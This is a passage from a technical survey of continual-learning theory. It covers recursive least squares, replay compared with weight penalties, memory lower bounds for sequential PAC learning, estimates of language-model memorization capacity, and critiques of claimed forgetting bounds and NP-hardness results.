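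This method is much older than the field of continual learning. Peng and Vidal (2025), in *Mathematics of Continual Learning*, trace it to Gauss. Engineers call it recursive least squares and usually update the inverse of XᵀX directly to avoid solving the equations again after each example. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) explains that the procedure gives the exact ridge regression solution for all the data so far. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

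When the tasks share a solution, the learner does not need to keep the totals. Peng and Vidal consider tasks of one example each, with linearly independent inputs. Their version of the ideal learner keeps its current weights and a matrix P that removes from any vector the part that would disturb earlier tasks. For a new example with input x, it computes x̄ = Px and moves the weights along x̄ until the error is zero.

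In the two-weight model, the projection P after task A turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂). Task B's input (1, 1) therefore becomes x̄ = (0, 1), so the learner changes only the second weight, moving from (1, 0) to (1, 2). Peng and Vidal prove that this learner always reaches the same weights as one that stores every example and refits them all at each step.

A related result suggests that a learner could not manage with much less than d(d + 1)/2 numbers. *Curvature as Decoder State* (Al Ahsan, Shihab and Swaqeeb, 2026) studies the reverse problem, removing data from a trained model on request. If the model's keeper can send an update after the request arrives, the update needs about d numbers, but a stored state that must be ready for a request in any of the d directions needs about d(d + 1)/2.

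Their theorem is about deletion, but a continual learner is in a similar position because it must decide what to keep before it knows the next task. When a new example arrives, the best weights shift by an amount that depends on the inverse of XᵀX. If two histories leave the same weights but different values of XᵀX, some next example will make their best weights differ.

Several methods apply this exact record to neural networks by freezing most of the network. *DS-AL* (2024) proves that if a classifier on top of a frozen network is trained in stages by recursive least squares, it ends with the same weights as one trained on all the data at once. *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025) uses a similar pair of stored matrices to update a router in a language model without old data. One of the matrices gains a column with each new task, so the record grows slightly.

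Both guarantees cover only the layer that learns. If the frozen features don't distinguish the classes in a later task, joint training of the whole network could do better.

Outside linear regression with squared error, the record is harder to compress. Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. The curvature of its loss depends on the current weights, so a single matrix no longer describes the loss everywhere. *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier proof that a compact set of memory vectors can reproduce the full gradient exactly. The number of vectors depends on the number of independent directions in the data, not on the number of examples. But the importance of each vector changes with the weights, and computing it requires all the old data, which a continual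 learner doesn't have. Jung and colleagues therefore use an approximation.

### Does the theorem explain why replay works?

Replay methods often outperform regularisation methods, and Knoblauch and colleagues claim that their theorem explains why. In their account, replay stores an approximate version of the earlier tasks, and a setting that solves both the stored examples and the new ones will usually lie close to the true intersection of solution sets. A weight penalty instead relies on an assumption about how the solution sets overlap, which is usually badly wrong.

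The theorem concerns perfect records. A replay buffer with a sample of the old data and a typical weight penalty are both imperfect records, and the theorem does not establish which loses less, so it does not support a general preference for replay.

Linear regression shows that penalties are not inherently worse. Jung and colleagues prove that, in this model, a quadratic penalty on weight changes is a perfect record of the loss on all the old data, apart from a constant, if it uses the full curvature matrix (essentially XᵀX) and measures changes from the jointly optimal weights.

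The result depends on how much information the penalty keeps. After task A, the two-weight model is at (1, 0). A penalty based on the full matrix is ½(w₁ − 1)², which doesn't restrict w₂, so learning task B moves the model to (1, 2), where it solves both tasks. A cruder penalty of the same strength, which penalizes changes to both weights equally, moves the model to (1⅔, ⅔). There it outputs 1⅔ instead of 1 on task A and 2⅓ instead of 3 on task B.

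Elastic weight consolidation falls between the two, because it keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. The diagonal is enough after task A, whose matrix is zero everywhere else. It is not enough if task B comes first, because B constrains only the sum of the weights, and the off-diagonal entries are needed to represent that constraint. Training on B from (0, 0) leads to (1½, 1½). Learning task A next with the diagonal penalty moves the weights to (1¼, 1½), which solves neither task. For 1,000 weights, the diagonal has 1,000 numbers and the full matrix has 500,500 distinct ones.

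The full curvature matrix is impractical for a whole neural network. *Forget About It* (2025) gives the size of ViT-Base, a common image model, as 86 million weights, so its matrix would have about 3.7 quadrillion distinct entries. The matrix would also describe the loss accurately only near the weights at which it was computed. A learner that keeps old examples can compute its loss on them at any weights, which is a more plausible reason for the success of replay than the memory theorem.

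Comparisons between replay and penalty methods can also be unfair if they ignore storage. *Forget About It* calculates that one saved copy of ViT-Base takes about 172 MB, while 2,000 uncompressed images take about 301 MB. A replay method that keeps 2,000 images therefore stores about 75% more than a penalty method that needs only one old copy of the weights.

Jung and colleagues compared methods with the same amount of memory by training a logistic regression classifier on Split-ImageNet, a benchmark that divides a large collection of labelled photographs into successive tasks. With memory equal to 0.3% of the data, replaying raw examples reached 30% accuracy. Their method, which stores a small set of vectors chosen to match the curvature of the loss on earlier tasks, reached 60%. With memory equal to 2% of the data, their method reached 74%, compared with 77.6% for joint training. These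 results may not carry over to deep networks because the classifier was linear, but they show that storing raw examples can waste memory.

Peng and colleagues analyze replay more directly. They assume that the tasks share a solution and that the loss never changes too abruptly as the weights change. They bound how far the total error of a learner that replays stored examples can exceed the lowest possible total over all the tasks. The bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of stored examples per task, and it doesn't depend on which random sample the learner keeps.

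The bound is useful only if the number of examples per task is much larger than n log n, where n is now the number of weights. For ViT-Base, n log n is about 1.6 billion. Replay works in practice with far fewer examples, for reasons this bound does not capture.

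## How fast does the memory needed grow with the number of tasks?

In linear regression, a perfect record of the past takes the same amount of memory for any number of tasks. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022) prove in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* that for some other kinds of task, the memory must grow in proportion to the number of tasks. The perfect memory theorem does not show this. They read it as implying only that a learner needs enough memory to store one solution, whose size does not depend on the number of tasks.

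### The learning problem

Chen and colleagues use the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which dates from 1984. The learner receives random examples from an unknown distribution, each an input labeled 0 or 1. It must return a function that labels new inputs from the same distribution with an error rate of at most ε. Because a random sample can be unrepresentative, the learner only has to succeed with 99% probability.

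The correct labels come from some function in a known family, called the hypothesis class. In one simple class, each function has a cut-off and labels every number at or above it 1 and every number below it 0. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the class can give every possible combination of labels. The cut-off class can give either label to any single number, but given two different numbers, it cannot label the smaller one 1 and the larger one 0, so its VC dimension is 1.

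From here on, d is the VC dimension instead of the number of weights, and b is the number of bits needed to write one input. Ignoring constants, db bits are enough to specify any function in the class, and d/ε examples are enough to learn one task.

A proper learner must return a function from the class, while an improper learner can return any function. A neural network that learns from cut-off data is improper, because the function it computes need not have a single cut-off. Improper learners have more freedom, so a limit that applies to them is a stronger result.

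In the continual version, the learner gets k tasks in order. It can draw as many examples as it likes during each task, but it can carry only a fixed number of bits to the next. At the end it must return one function whose error is at most ε on every task. Chen and colleagues assume that some function in the class is correct on all the tasks, so the tasks don't conflict.

### A training set for every task

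Their main result, Theorem 1.1, is that for some hypothesis classes, every learner that goes through the tasks once needs on the order of

kdb/ε bits.

This holds for improper learners, and it holds even with unlimited examples and unlimited computing time. (Strictly, the sequence has k + 1 tasks and the class has a VC dimension of up to 2d. The error ε must be at most 0.01, and b must be large compared with the logarithm of kd/ε.)

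Suppose there are 100 tasks, the VC dimension is 1,000, each input is 100 bits and the allowed error is 1%. Naming one function in the class takes about 1,000 × 100 = 10⁵ bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. Learning one task takes about 1,000/0.01 = 10⁵ examples, which occupy 10⁷ bits. For all 100 tasks, the formula gives 100 times that, 10⁹ bits or 125 megabytes.

A learner could therefore meet the bound simply by storing an ordinary training set from each task and finding a function that fits all of them at the end. For the hardest classes, no method that sees the tasks once can use much less memory.

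### Why the learner must remember so much

A simplified version of the proof shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose each input consists of a block number from 1 to 100 and a position from 1 to 1,000. There are 100 tasks, each containing a single input with the label 1. Task 1's input is in block 1, task 2's is in block 2, and so on. A function that always answers 1 makes no mistakes on these tasks, so the learner seems to have nothing to remember so far.

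The last task then contains 500 other positions from a single block, say block 37, all labeled 0. One solution that fits every task answers 1 everywhere outside block 37 and, inside it, only at the position from task 37. To find this solution, the learner must know that position, at least roughly. It couldn't predict that block 37 would matter, so it had to remember something about all 100 blocks.

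The learner could instead remember which 500 positions have the label 0, but that takes almost 1,000 bits, as much as storing the position in every block at about 10 bits each.

Chen and colleagues turn this into a proof using communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to work out an answer together. Alice holds the first k tasks and Bob holds the last one. Alice runs the learner on her tasks and sends the contents of its memory to Bob, who continues running it on his. If Bob cannot succeed without a long message, the learner needs a large memory.

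The argument fails with only these two people. Alice can send Bob any function in the class that fits her tasks, which takes only about db bits. Bob then returns a function that gives the correct label for every input in his own task and matches Alice's function everywhere else. In the example, Alice's function always outputs 1, and Bob adds a list of 500 exceptions. The combined function makes no mistakes, but the list is part of the function Bob returns, and a real learner would have to store it.

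Adding a third person, Charlie, closes this loophole. Bob sends the learner's final memory to Charlie, who receives one test input and must label it using only Bob's message. The final function must now fit in the learner's memory too. Either Alice's message contains information about all the blocks, or Bob's message contains a long list.

The simplified version does not yet give the factor b, because the learner doesn't need to remember exact positions. It could divide the positions in each block into 100 groups and remember only which group contained the one it saw. If it answered 1 for that whole group, it would be wrong on only about 1% of the other positions. The group number takes 7 bits even if the block has a trillion positions.

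To prevent this, Chen and colleagues replace each position with a line on a grid of p by p points, where p is a prime number and arithmetic wraps around at the edges. An early task now contains the points on certain lines, with each point labeled 1. The last task contains points labeled 0. These points avoid the correct line in each part of the block, but they also avoid many decoy lines, so they do not reveal which line is correct.

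A rough hint no longer helps, because lines spread across the whole grid. Suppose the hint leaves p possible lines and the learner answers 1 on at least 90% of the points on each. It then answers 1 on more than 40% of the grid. At least 80% of the grid has the label 0, so the learner is wrong on at least 20% of the grid. To avoid this, the learner must narrow the grid's p² lines to fewer than p, which takes about log₂ p bits per line. This number grows in proportion to b.

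The factor 1/ε comes from giving each early task many blocks. If a task had too many blocks, a learner with an error allowance of ε could ignore some of them entirely. Chen and colleagues use about 1/(100ε) blocks per task, few enough that getting even 1% of one block wrong uses up the allowance.

The constants in this construction matter. With an allowed error of 1%, it has only one block per task, and the 100 blocks contain 10⁵ lines in total. With 100-bit inputs, each line takes about 83 bits to describe, so a learner could store them all exactly in about 8 million bits. The proof shows that the memory required doubles when the number of tasks doubles or the allowed error halves, but it does not show that 10⁹ bits are needed at these values.

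### What the worst case implies for natural tasks

Theorem 1.1 applies to some hypothesis classes, and others need far less memory. For the cut-off class, a learner can keep only the largest number it has seen with the label 0 and the smallest with the label 1. Any cut-off between them fits every example from every task. With 100-bit inputs, this takes 200 bits for any number of tasks. The fixed record in linear regression is a similar case. The theorem rules out a general method that always needs less memory than kdb/ε, but a particular family of tasks may still have a compact record.

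The hard sequence is also hard only for a learner that doesn't know which task it faces. Every example in the first k tasks has the label 1 and every example in the last task has the label 0, so a learner that is told the task at test time can answer without remembering anything about the lines. In general, a learner that is told the task can store one function per task, which takes about kdb bits, or 10⁷ in the example. The factor 1/ε is part of the extra memory needed to work out the task from the input.

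Natural task sequences are unlikely to be as difficult as this one, in which the last task depends on exactly the details that earlier tasks did not require. A milder form of the problem occurs in class-incremental learning. A network trained to tell zeros from ones may not keep the details that distinguish a zero from a six, which it needs once sixes are added.

Chen and colleagues call their lower bound "devastating" and conclude that each new task essentially needs a new device. They also acknowledge that worst-case limits often predict practical progress badly, especially in machine learning. Even in the worst case, the memory needed grows only linearly with the number of tasks. That is a nuisance for a robot with a small memory, but a data centre could store far more than the 125 megabytes needed for 100 tasks.

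### Seeing the tasks more than once

The requirement falls sharply if the learner can go through the whole sequence several times. Theorem 1.2 describes an improper learner that works for every hypothesis class and, with c passes, needs about

(k/ε)^(2/c) × db bits.

In the example, k/ε is 10,000. With four passes, the exponent is ½, so the first factor is 100 and the learner needs about 10⁷ bits of memory, compared with 10⁹ for one pass. With 37 passes, the first factor is less than 2, so the memory needed is close to that for a single task, apart from logarithmic factors.

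The method is a form of boosting, which combines several crude functions into an accurate one. In each pass, the learner collects a modest training set from all the tasks, finds a function in the class that fits it, keeps the function and discards the examples. In the next pass, it favours examples that the earlier functions got wrong. It identifies these by running its stored functions on each new example and counting their mistakes, so it does not need to keep a list. Finally, it predicts each label by a vote of the stored functions.

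More passes save memory because each function can then be less accurate. Each task makes up a hundredth of the mixture and is allowed a 1% error rate, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 on the whole mixture guarantees success on every task. A single function that accurate needs about 10⁷ training examples, or 10⁹ bits. With four passes, each function can be wrong on about 1 in 570 examples from its own reweighted mixture, and with 37 passes it can be wrong on about 1 in 7.

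The figures of 10⁷ and 10⁹ bits both leave out constants and logarithms. At the accuracy the algorithm requires for each function, the training set for four passes takes closer to 6 × 10⁷ bits, which is more than the 8 × 10⁶ bits that would be enough to record the hard sequence in a single pass. The theorems therefore guarantee an advantage for extra passes only in larger problems, where k/ε is much greater than 10,000.

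Extra passes reduce memory far less for proper learners. By Theorem 1.3, for some classes a proper learner with c passes still needs roughly kdb/(c³ε) bits, so c passes reduce the memory by a factor of at most about c³. The difference between proper and improper learners is small in the example but large when k/ε is 10¹². An improper learner could then get close to single-task memory in about 110 passes, whereas a proper learner would need at least about 10,000 for these classes.

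The proof uses a puzzle called pointer chasing. Alice and Bob each hold a table of numbers. An entry in Alice's table gives a position in Bob's, the entry there gives a position in Alice's, and so on. Each pass through the tasks lets them exchange only a few messages, so with too few passes they must send a large part of their tables. Chen and colleagues design the hypothesis class so that naming a correct function amounts to following the pointers.

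Every example in this sequence has the label 1, so an improper learner could solve it by always answering 1. The sequence is hard only because a proper learner must return a function from the class, and the class doesn't contain that constant function. Chen and colleagues regard deep networks as improper learners, which makes Theorem 1.3 less relevant to deep networks than Theorem 1.1.

Repeated passes are realistic for some learners, such as a delivery robot that travels the same streets every day. Chen and colleagues also take their result as a sign that replay is promising. But their result is only loosely connected to replay, because each pass in their algorithm provides fresh examples from the old tasks without using any memory, whereas a replay buffer takes up part of the learner state.

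### Counting bits

A simpler limit applies when the tasks have nothing in common. Suppose that the learner state has C bits, that there are K independent tasks, and that good performance on each one requires at least R bits of information about it. Then the learner cannot perform well on all of them if

KR > C.

The state can hold at most C bits of information about all the tasks together. If the tasks are independent, the amounts of information about each one add up to at most C. Good performance on all K tasks would need KR bits, which is more than the state can hold.

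For example, if each task consists of 100 yes-or-no questions with random answers, perfect recall takes 100 bits per task, so a 1,000-bit state has room for 10 tasks. With 20 tasks the learner must make mistakes, but it doesn't have to forget 10 of the tasks completely. The state then has half a bit per answer, and at that rate the best possible code (for long lists of answers) still gets about 89% right. A full memory therefore does not by itself cause sudden, nearly complete forgetting.

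Unlike Theorem 1.1, this limit applies equally to joint training and does not depend on the order of the tasks. In the hard sequence that Chen and colleagues construct, a learner that saw all the tasks together could write its final answer in about db bits, since it would know which block mattered. A learner that sees the tasks one after another needs up to about k/ε times as much memory.

### How much a language model can store

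Applying the counting bound to a real network requires an estimate of C. Each weight of a language model usually has 16 or 32 bits, but training may not be able to use them all. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how many of those bits training does use by training models on sequences of random tokens. Random sequences contain no information about one another, so a model can predict one better than chance only if it has stored information about that sequence.

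The amount a model stores about a sequence is how many fewer bits the sequence takes up when compressed using the model's predictions. For example, a sequence of 64 tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities, contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If the trained model's predictions compress it to 100 bits, the model has stored 604 bits about it. As Morris and colleagues increased the amount of training data, the total stored rose and then levelled off. For GPT-style models, it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (an adjustable number in the model, such as a weight). The average was 3.5 with 16-bit parameters and 3.8 with 32-bit ones, so doubling the precision increased capacity by less than a tenth.

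In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the measurement and extended it to LoRA adapters, which are small sets of new weights trained on top of a frozen model. Adapters are a common way to teach a model something new with little compute. A small model stored 3.95 bits per parameter when all its weights were trained, in line with the earlier result, while adapters on the same model stored between 2.0 and 3.4.

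Other estimates are lower. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier obtained a figure of about 2 by training models on invented facts, which *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares with the figure of 3.6. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives 0.78 for a family of tiny transformers trained on random labels. The smallest of these transformers stored fewer than 5,000 bits.

| Source | What the researchers trained | Bits per trained parameter |
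|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | whole GPT-style models, on random tokens | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | a whole model with 2.2 million parameters, on random tokens | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | LoRA adapters on the same model | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Tan and colleagues | the smallest type of LoRA adapter, on two larger models | 2.0 to 2.5 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | language models, on invented facts | about 2 |
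| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | tiny transformers, on random labels | 0.78 |

These figures describe what training achieved, not hard limits. Tan and colleagues found that stopping after 16,000 training steps instead of 256,000 gave figures 14% to 34% lower. Adapter placement also mattered. Adapters on the layers that process each token separately stored about 1.5 times as much as similarly sized adapters on the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

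At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If each task consists of 10,000 unrelated facts of 20 bits each, or 200,000 bits, the model has room for about 144,000 tasks. The smallest type of adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, has 550,000 parameters and stored about 1.2 million bits, enough for six tasks. A developer who kept updating this adapter would reach the counting limit at the seventh task, however good the training method.

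The figure for the whole model is too generous, because a pretrained model already stores information from its training. Morris and colleagues give the example of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times its estimated capacity. Their experiments suggest that when a model's capacity fills up, it stores less about individual examples and more about general patterns. New facts must then use capacity that already holds what the model learned earlier.

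The number of bits a task requires is also uncertain, because it depends partly on the training method. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter to add three-digit numbers in two ways, by showing it correct answers and by rewarding its own correct attempts. At equal accuracy, the adapter trained on correct answers had stored about three times as much information about its particular training examples. Much of what a model stores about a task may therefore be unnecessary for the skill.

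### A trilemma and a bound that fails

Cheng (2026), in *Context Channel Capacity*, a preprint from March, uses the counting bound to derive an "impossibility triangle". According to this result, a learner cannot have all three of the following properties:

- It never forgets.
- Its new weights depend only on its old weights and the current task's data.
- Its size does not grow with the number of tasks.

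The proof assumes independent tasks and applies when there are more than C/R of them, because a learner of fixed size then runs out of memory. With fewer tasks, the proof does not rule out a learner with all three properties.

The proof doesn't depend on the second property, since joint training in a model of fixed size runs into the same limit, so relaxing that property doesn't avoid the limit. Cheng lists replay as a way around it because replay revisits old data, but a buffer of fixed size only adds a fixed number of bits to C. Cheng also lists the hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of a second network from a signal that identifies the task. Cheng trains the hypernetwork on all the tasks jointly, which avoids sequential learning, but the hypernetwork still has to store information about each task. Cheng estimates that its task signal could in principle support about 8.5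 × 10¹⁷ tasks. But the generator has only about 350,000 weights, which at 32 bits each hold about 11 million bits, so it could not retain even one bit about each of that many independent tasks.

Limited capacity does not explain the forgetting in Cheng's own experiments either. They use a network of about 235,000 weights on Split-MNIST, a benchmark that divides handwritten digits into five tasks. When trained with elastic weight consolidation, the network forgot almost everything, which Cheng attributes to exhausted capacity. But memorizing which of the ten digits each of the 5,000 training images shows would take about 17,000 bits. The network could hold more than 180,000 bits even at 0.78 bits per weight, the lowest of the estimates for whole models.

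Cheng also proposes a stronger bound. The "context capacity" of a learner is the maximum amount of information that a signal about the current task can convey to the weights the learner uses for its predictions. A learner that uses the same weights for every task has a context capacity of zero. If T is the task's identity and H(T) the number of bits needed to specify it, the claim is

average forgetting ≥ (1 − context capacity / H(T)) × maximum forgetting,

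where the maximum is the forgetting of a model that retains only the latest task. A learner with zero context capacity should therefore forget as much as possible, whatever its training method. On Split-MNIST the maximum is about 97%, and Cheng's own results contradict the claim:

| Method | Measured context capacity | Minimum forgetting by the bound | Measured forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | about 97% | 97.1% |
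| Elastic weight consolidation | 0 | about 97% | 97.6% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 0 | about 97% | 54.8% |
| Replay | 0 | about 97% | 12.5% |
| Hypernetwork | close to 1 | 0% in Cheng's account | 0.0% |

Replay has zero context capacity but forgets only 12.5%. Learning without Forgetting, which penalizes changes in the old model's outputs, stores no old examples and still forgets far less than the supposed minimum. Cheng nevertheless calls the bound tight, arguing that it separates methods that forget nothing from those that forget something.

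One of the proof's two mistakes is a step that removes a "−1" from the numerator of the lower bound, which makes the bound larger than the previous line justifies. With the −1 restored, the minimum forgetting for five tasks and zero context capacity is about 64%, or 66% of the maximum. Results from replay and Learning without Forgetting still contradict this bound.

The more serious mistake is assuming that a learner performs at chance level on a task if the task cannot be identified from the weights. This is false when the same weights solve every task. In the two-weight model, the weights (1, 2) solve task A, task B and a third task that requires the output 2 for the input (0, 1). A learner that keeps these weights throughout has zero context capacity and forgets nothing, although the bound implies that it forgets as much as possible.

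The tasks in Split-MNIST do not conflict either, so a single set of weights can in principle serve them all.

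## Is learning without forgetting computationally intractable?

Chen and colleagues prove their memory bound even for learners with unlimited computing time. A real learner must also find a shared solution in a reasonable time, and Knoblauch and colleagues' other main claim is that this search is NP-hard. The claim is wrong for the linear models they use as their example. It holds for some other models, but joint training is also NP-hard for those.

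### What NP-hard means

Complexity theory mostly studies yes-or-no questions and how the time needed to answer them grows with input size. The class P contains the questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

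A standard example is 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the question is whether some assignment meets them all. Checking one assignment is easy, but 60 variables have about 10¹⁸ assignments, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. 3-SAT is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. It is also in NP itself, which makes it NP-complete. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, which is equivalent to P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

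### From learning to intersecting sets

Let A be the set of weight settings that solve all the tasks so far, and B the set that solve the next task. An optimal learner must finish the next task with weights that lie in both sets. Knoblauch and colleagues conclude in their Lemma 2 that optimal learning is at least as hard as deciding whether A and B intersect. In their proof, they run the learner and answer "yes" if it returns weights in both sets.

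The lemma, like the memory theorem, needs the repaired definition of an optimal learner, which is one that finds a shared solution whenever one exists. Under the original definition, the answer to whether the tasks share a solution is always "yes". If a learner that meets the repaired definition runs in polynomial time, we can use it to decide whether any sequence of tasks has a shared solution. We run it on the sequence, stop it when its time is up, and test its weights on every task. If the weights solve every task, a shared solution exists; otherwise there is none, because the learner would have found it. The only extra requirement is a quick way to test whether given weights solve a task.

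By the same argument, assuming that a shared solution exists doesn't make the search easier in the worst case. If a fast learner worked only when a shared solution existed, we could still decide whether one exists by running the learner up to a time limit and testing its output.

### The linear regression example

The difficulty of the search therefore depends on the shapes of the solution sets. Knoblauch and colleagues claim in their Theorem 1 that optimal learning is NP-hard if the possible solution sets include all polytopes or all tropical hypersurfaces. A polytope is a bounded shape with flat sides, such as a polygon or a cube, in any number of dimensions.

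Knoblauch and colleagues illustrate the polytope case with linear regression with a tolerance. The weights solve a task if the output is within ε of the required output on every example. Each example therefore contributes two linear inequalities, an upper and a lower bound on the output, and the solution set of a task with n examples is the region where all 2n inequalities hold. Since the data could produce any polytope, they conclude that the problem is NP-hard "even for extremely simple models".

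In the two-weight model with ε = 0.1, the inequalities for tasks A and B are

0.9 ≤ w₁ ≤ 1.1

2.9 ≤ w₁ + w₂ ≤ 3.1.

To find a shared solution, the learner combines the two lists and looks for values that satisfy all four inequalities, such as (1, 2). This is a linear programme, and linear programming has had a polynomial-time algorithm since 1979.

Task D adds the constraint 4.9 ≤ w₂ ≤ 5.1, which leaves no solution. The lower limits on w₁ and w₂ add up to 5.8, but task B allows a sum of at most 3.1. Linear programming detects contradictions like this as reliably as it finds solutions. It can also treat ε as another unknown and minimize it. For tasks A, B and D, the smallest workable tolerance is 1, which the model achieves at (0, 4), the same compromise that joint training reached.

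The learner can often shorten its list, too. Suppose a new task requires the output 0.4 for the input (0, 0.2), so that w₂ must lie between 1.5 and 2.5. Tasks A and B already confine w₂ to between 1.8 and 2.2, so the learner can discard the new inequalities. It can find redundant inequalities by solving one linear programme for each inequality. In the worst case none are redundant and the list grows with every task, but this is a problem of memory rather than computational intractability.

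Knoblauch and colleagues also consider a softer criterion, an average absolute error of at most ε. Its solution set can have 2ⁿ sides for n examples, one for each combination of positive and negative errors. For 20 examples, that is more than a million sides. The learner can avoid writing them all out by introducing one extra unknown per example to bound the size of that example's error, and requiring these bounds to average at most ε. This takes 41 inequalities for 20 examples.

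### What the cited proofs show about polytopes

Knoblauch and colleagues give a one-sentence proof of the polytope case, treating it as a simple application of two works by Hans Raj Tiwary, but neither work establishes what the proof needs.

The two standard ways to describe a polytope are to list its sides (one inequality each) or its corners. Tiwary (2008) shows in *On the Hardness of Computing Intersection, Union and Minkowski Sum of Polytopes* that, for several combinations of these descriptions, it is NP-complete to decide whether the intersection of two polytopes differs from a proposed third polytope. Therefore, unless P = NP, no algorithm can always list the intersection's corners in time polynomial in the combined length of the input and the list.

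Describing an intersection of polytopes completely is much harder than finding a single point in it. Suppose 20 weights must each lie between 0 and 1. These limits make a cube with 40 sides and 1,048,576 corners. One of Tiwary's proofs starts from the earlier result that it is NP-complete to decide whether a polytope described by its sides sticks out of another described by its corners. The cube lies entirely inside another polytope exactly when their intersection is the cube itself. A fast way to check proposed intersections would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether any corner of the cube sticks out.

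A continual learner needs only one point that the polytopes share. Linear programming can find such a point even if one polytope is given as a list of its corners. A point belongs to that polytope exactly when it is a weighted average of the corners, so the linear program can include the weights as extra unknowns.

| Problem | How the two polytopes are described | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Find a common point or show that there is none | in either way | polynomial time |
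| List the sides of the intersection | both by sides | polynomial time |
| List the sides of the intersection | one by sides, one by corners | NP-hard |
| List the corners of the intersection | both by corners, or one of each | NP-hard |
| List the corners of the intersection | both by sides | unknown when Tiwary wrote |

The regression example belongs in the first row. Even a learner that wanted to keep all the shared solutions would need only the second row, because the data describe each solution set by its sides. Tiwary sets that case aside because linear programming can solve it. In his doctoral thesis, *Complexity of Some Polyhedral Enumeration Problems* (2008), which Knoblauch and colleagues also cite, he again calls the case easy and contrasts it with almost all other descriptions.

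A learner that stores the inequalities and solves a linear programme after each task finds a shared solution in polynomial time whenever one exists, so the regression example is not NP-hard unless P = NP.

The error affects more than one example. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that learning without forgetting must also be NP-hard for neural networks, because the networks' solution sets are at least as hard to intersect as polytopes (flat-sided shapes). But intersecting polytopes is easy, so the comparison does not show that the problem is hard for networks. Peng and colleagues repeat the claim that intersecting polytopes is NP-hard.

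### Tropical hypersurfaces

The tropical half of Theorem 1 has better support. Given several linear functions, their tropical hypersurface is the set of points where at least two of them tie for smallest. For the functions 2x, x and 1, these points are x = 0 and x = 1.

Theobald proves in *On the frontiers of polynomial computations in tropical geometry* that deciding whether a collection of tropical hypersurfaces has a common point is NP-complete. The proof encodes 3-SAT as a collection of hypersurfaces. One hypersurface per variable, built from the three functions above, forces that variable to be 0 (false) or 1 (true). Others represent the conditions. For "x₁ or x₂", at least two of the functions x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 1, x₂ + 1 and 2 tie for smallest exactly where x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 1. Conditions with three variables take a little more work. A point common to all the hypersurfaces is an assignment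 that meets all the conditions.

The result depends on the number of hypersurfaces growing with the input. For any fixed number, Theobald gives a polynomial-time algorithm. It tries every pair of functions that could tie on each hypersurface, and each combination of pairs leaves a linear programme to solve. If every hypersurface comes from 10 functions, there are 45 possible pairs for each. Two hypersurfaces then need at most 2,025 linear programmes, but 20 could need about 10³³. So if each task's solution set is a tropical hypersurface, it is easy to find a solution shared by any two tasks, and the difficulty comes from long sequences.

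This is enough to support the tropical half of Theorem 1 once the definition of an optimal learner is corrected, but Knoblauch and colleagues do not name any model whose solution sets are tropical hypersurfaces.

### A single neuron is hard enough

A much simpler model can show where the hardness comes from, though this argument is not in the paper. Consider a neuron that computes a weighted sum of its d inputs and outputs the absolute value. Two neurons with opposite weights, each of which outputs its weighted sum when positive and 0 otherwise, add up to the same output.

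The first d tasks each have one example. In task i, the ith input is 1, all the others are 0, and the required output is 1, so weight i must be 1 or −1. In the final task, the input is a list of whole numbers and the required output is 0. For the list (3, 1, 2), the weights (1, −1, −1) work, because 3 − 1 − 2 = 0. For (4, 1, 1), no choice of signs gives 0.

The learner must therefore divide the numbers into two groups with equal sums. This is the partition problem, which is NP-complete when the numbers can have many digits. Each task is trivial on its own, and the learner needs very little memory, since "every weight is 1 or −1" fully records the first d tasks. The only hard part is using that record to solve the last task.

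The neuron is just as hard to train when the learner sees all d + 1 examples together as when they arrive in sequence. Similar results for ordinary training go back to the late 1980s, when Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether a network of three threshold neurons can fit a given training set is NP-complete.

With enough storage, learning without forgetting takes polynomial time whenever joint training does, because a learner that keeps all its data can retrain from scratch after every task. With 100 tasks of equal size, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 tasks' worth of data, about 50 times as much as a single joint run. If joint training is NP-hard, so is learning without forgetting, because the learner must end with weights that solve all the tasks.

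Joint training has the same worst-case hardness as continual learning, yet it usually works, which is why researchers use it as the yardstick. This undermines Knoblauch and colleagues' argument that NP-hardness explains why reliable continual learning methods have been so difficult to design. In Störk's language models, for example, joint training avoided much of the forgetting. This means an ordinary training method found weights that served the four domains better than the sequential learner's did. Something other than the difficulty of the joint problem kept the sequential learner from reaching them.

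### Convex and general solution sets

The regression example is easy because its solution sets are convex, meaning that the line segment between any two solutions contains only solutions. The solution set of the neuron's first task has two separate pieces, w₁ = 1 and w₁ = −1, and each new task of this kind doubles the number of pieces. After 20 such tasks, the shared solutions are 1,048,576 isolated points.

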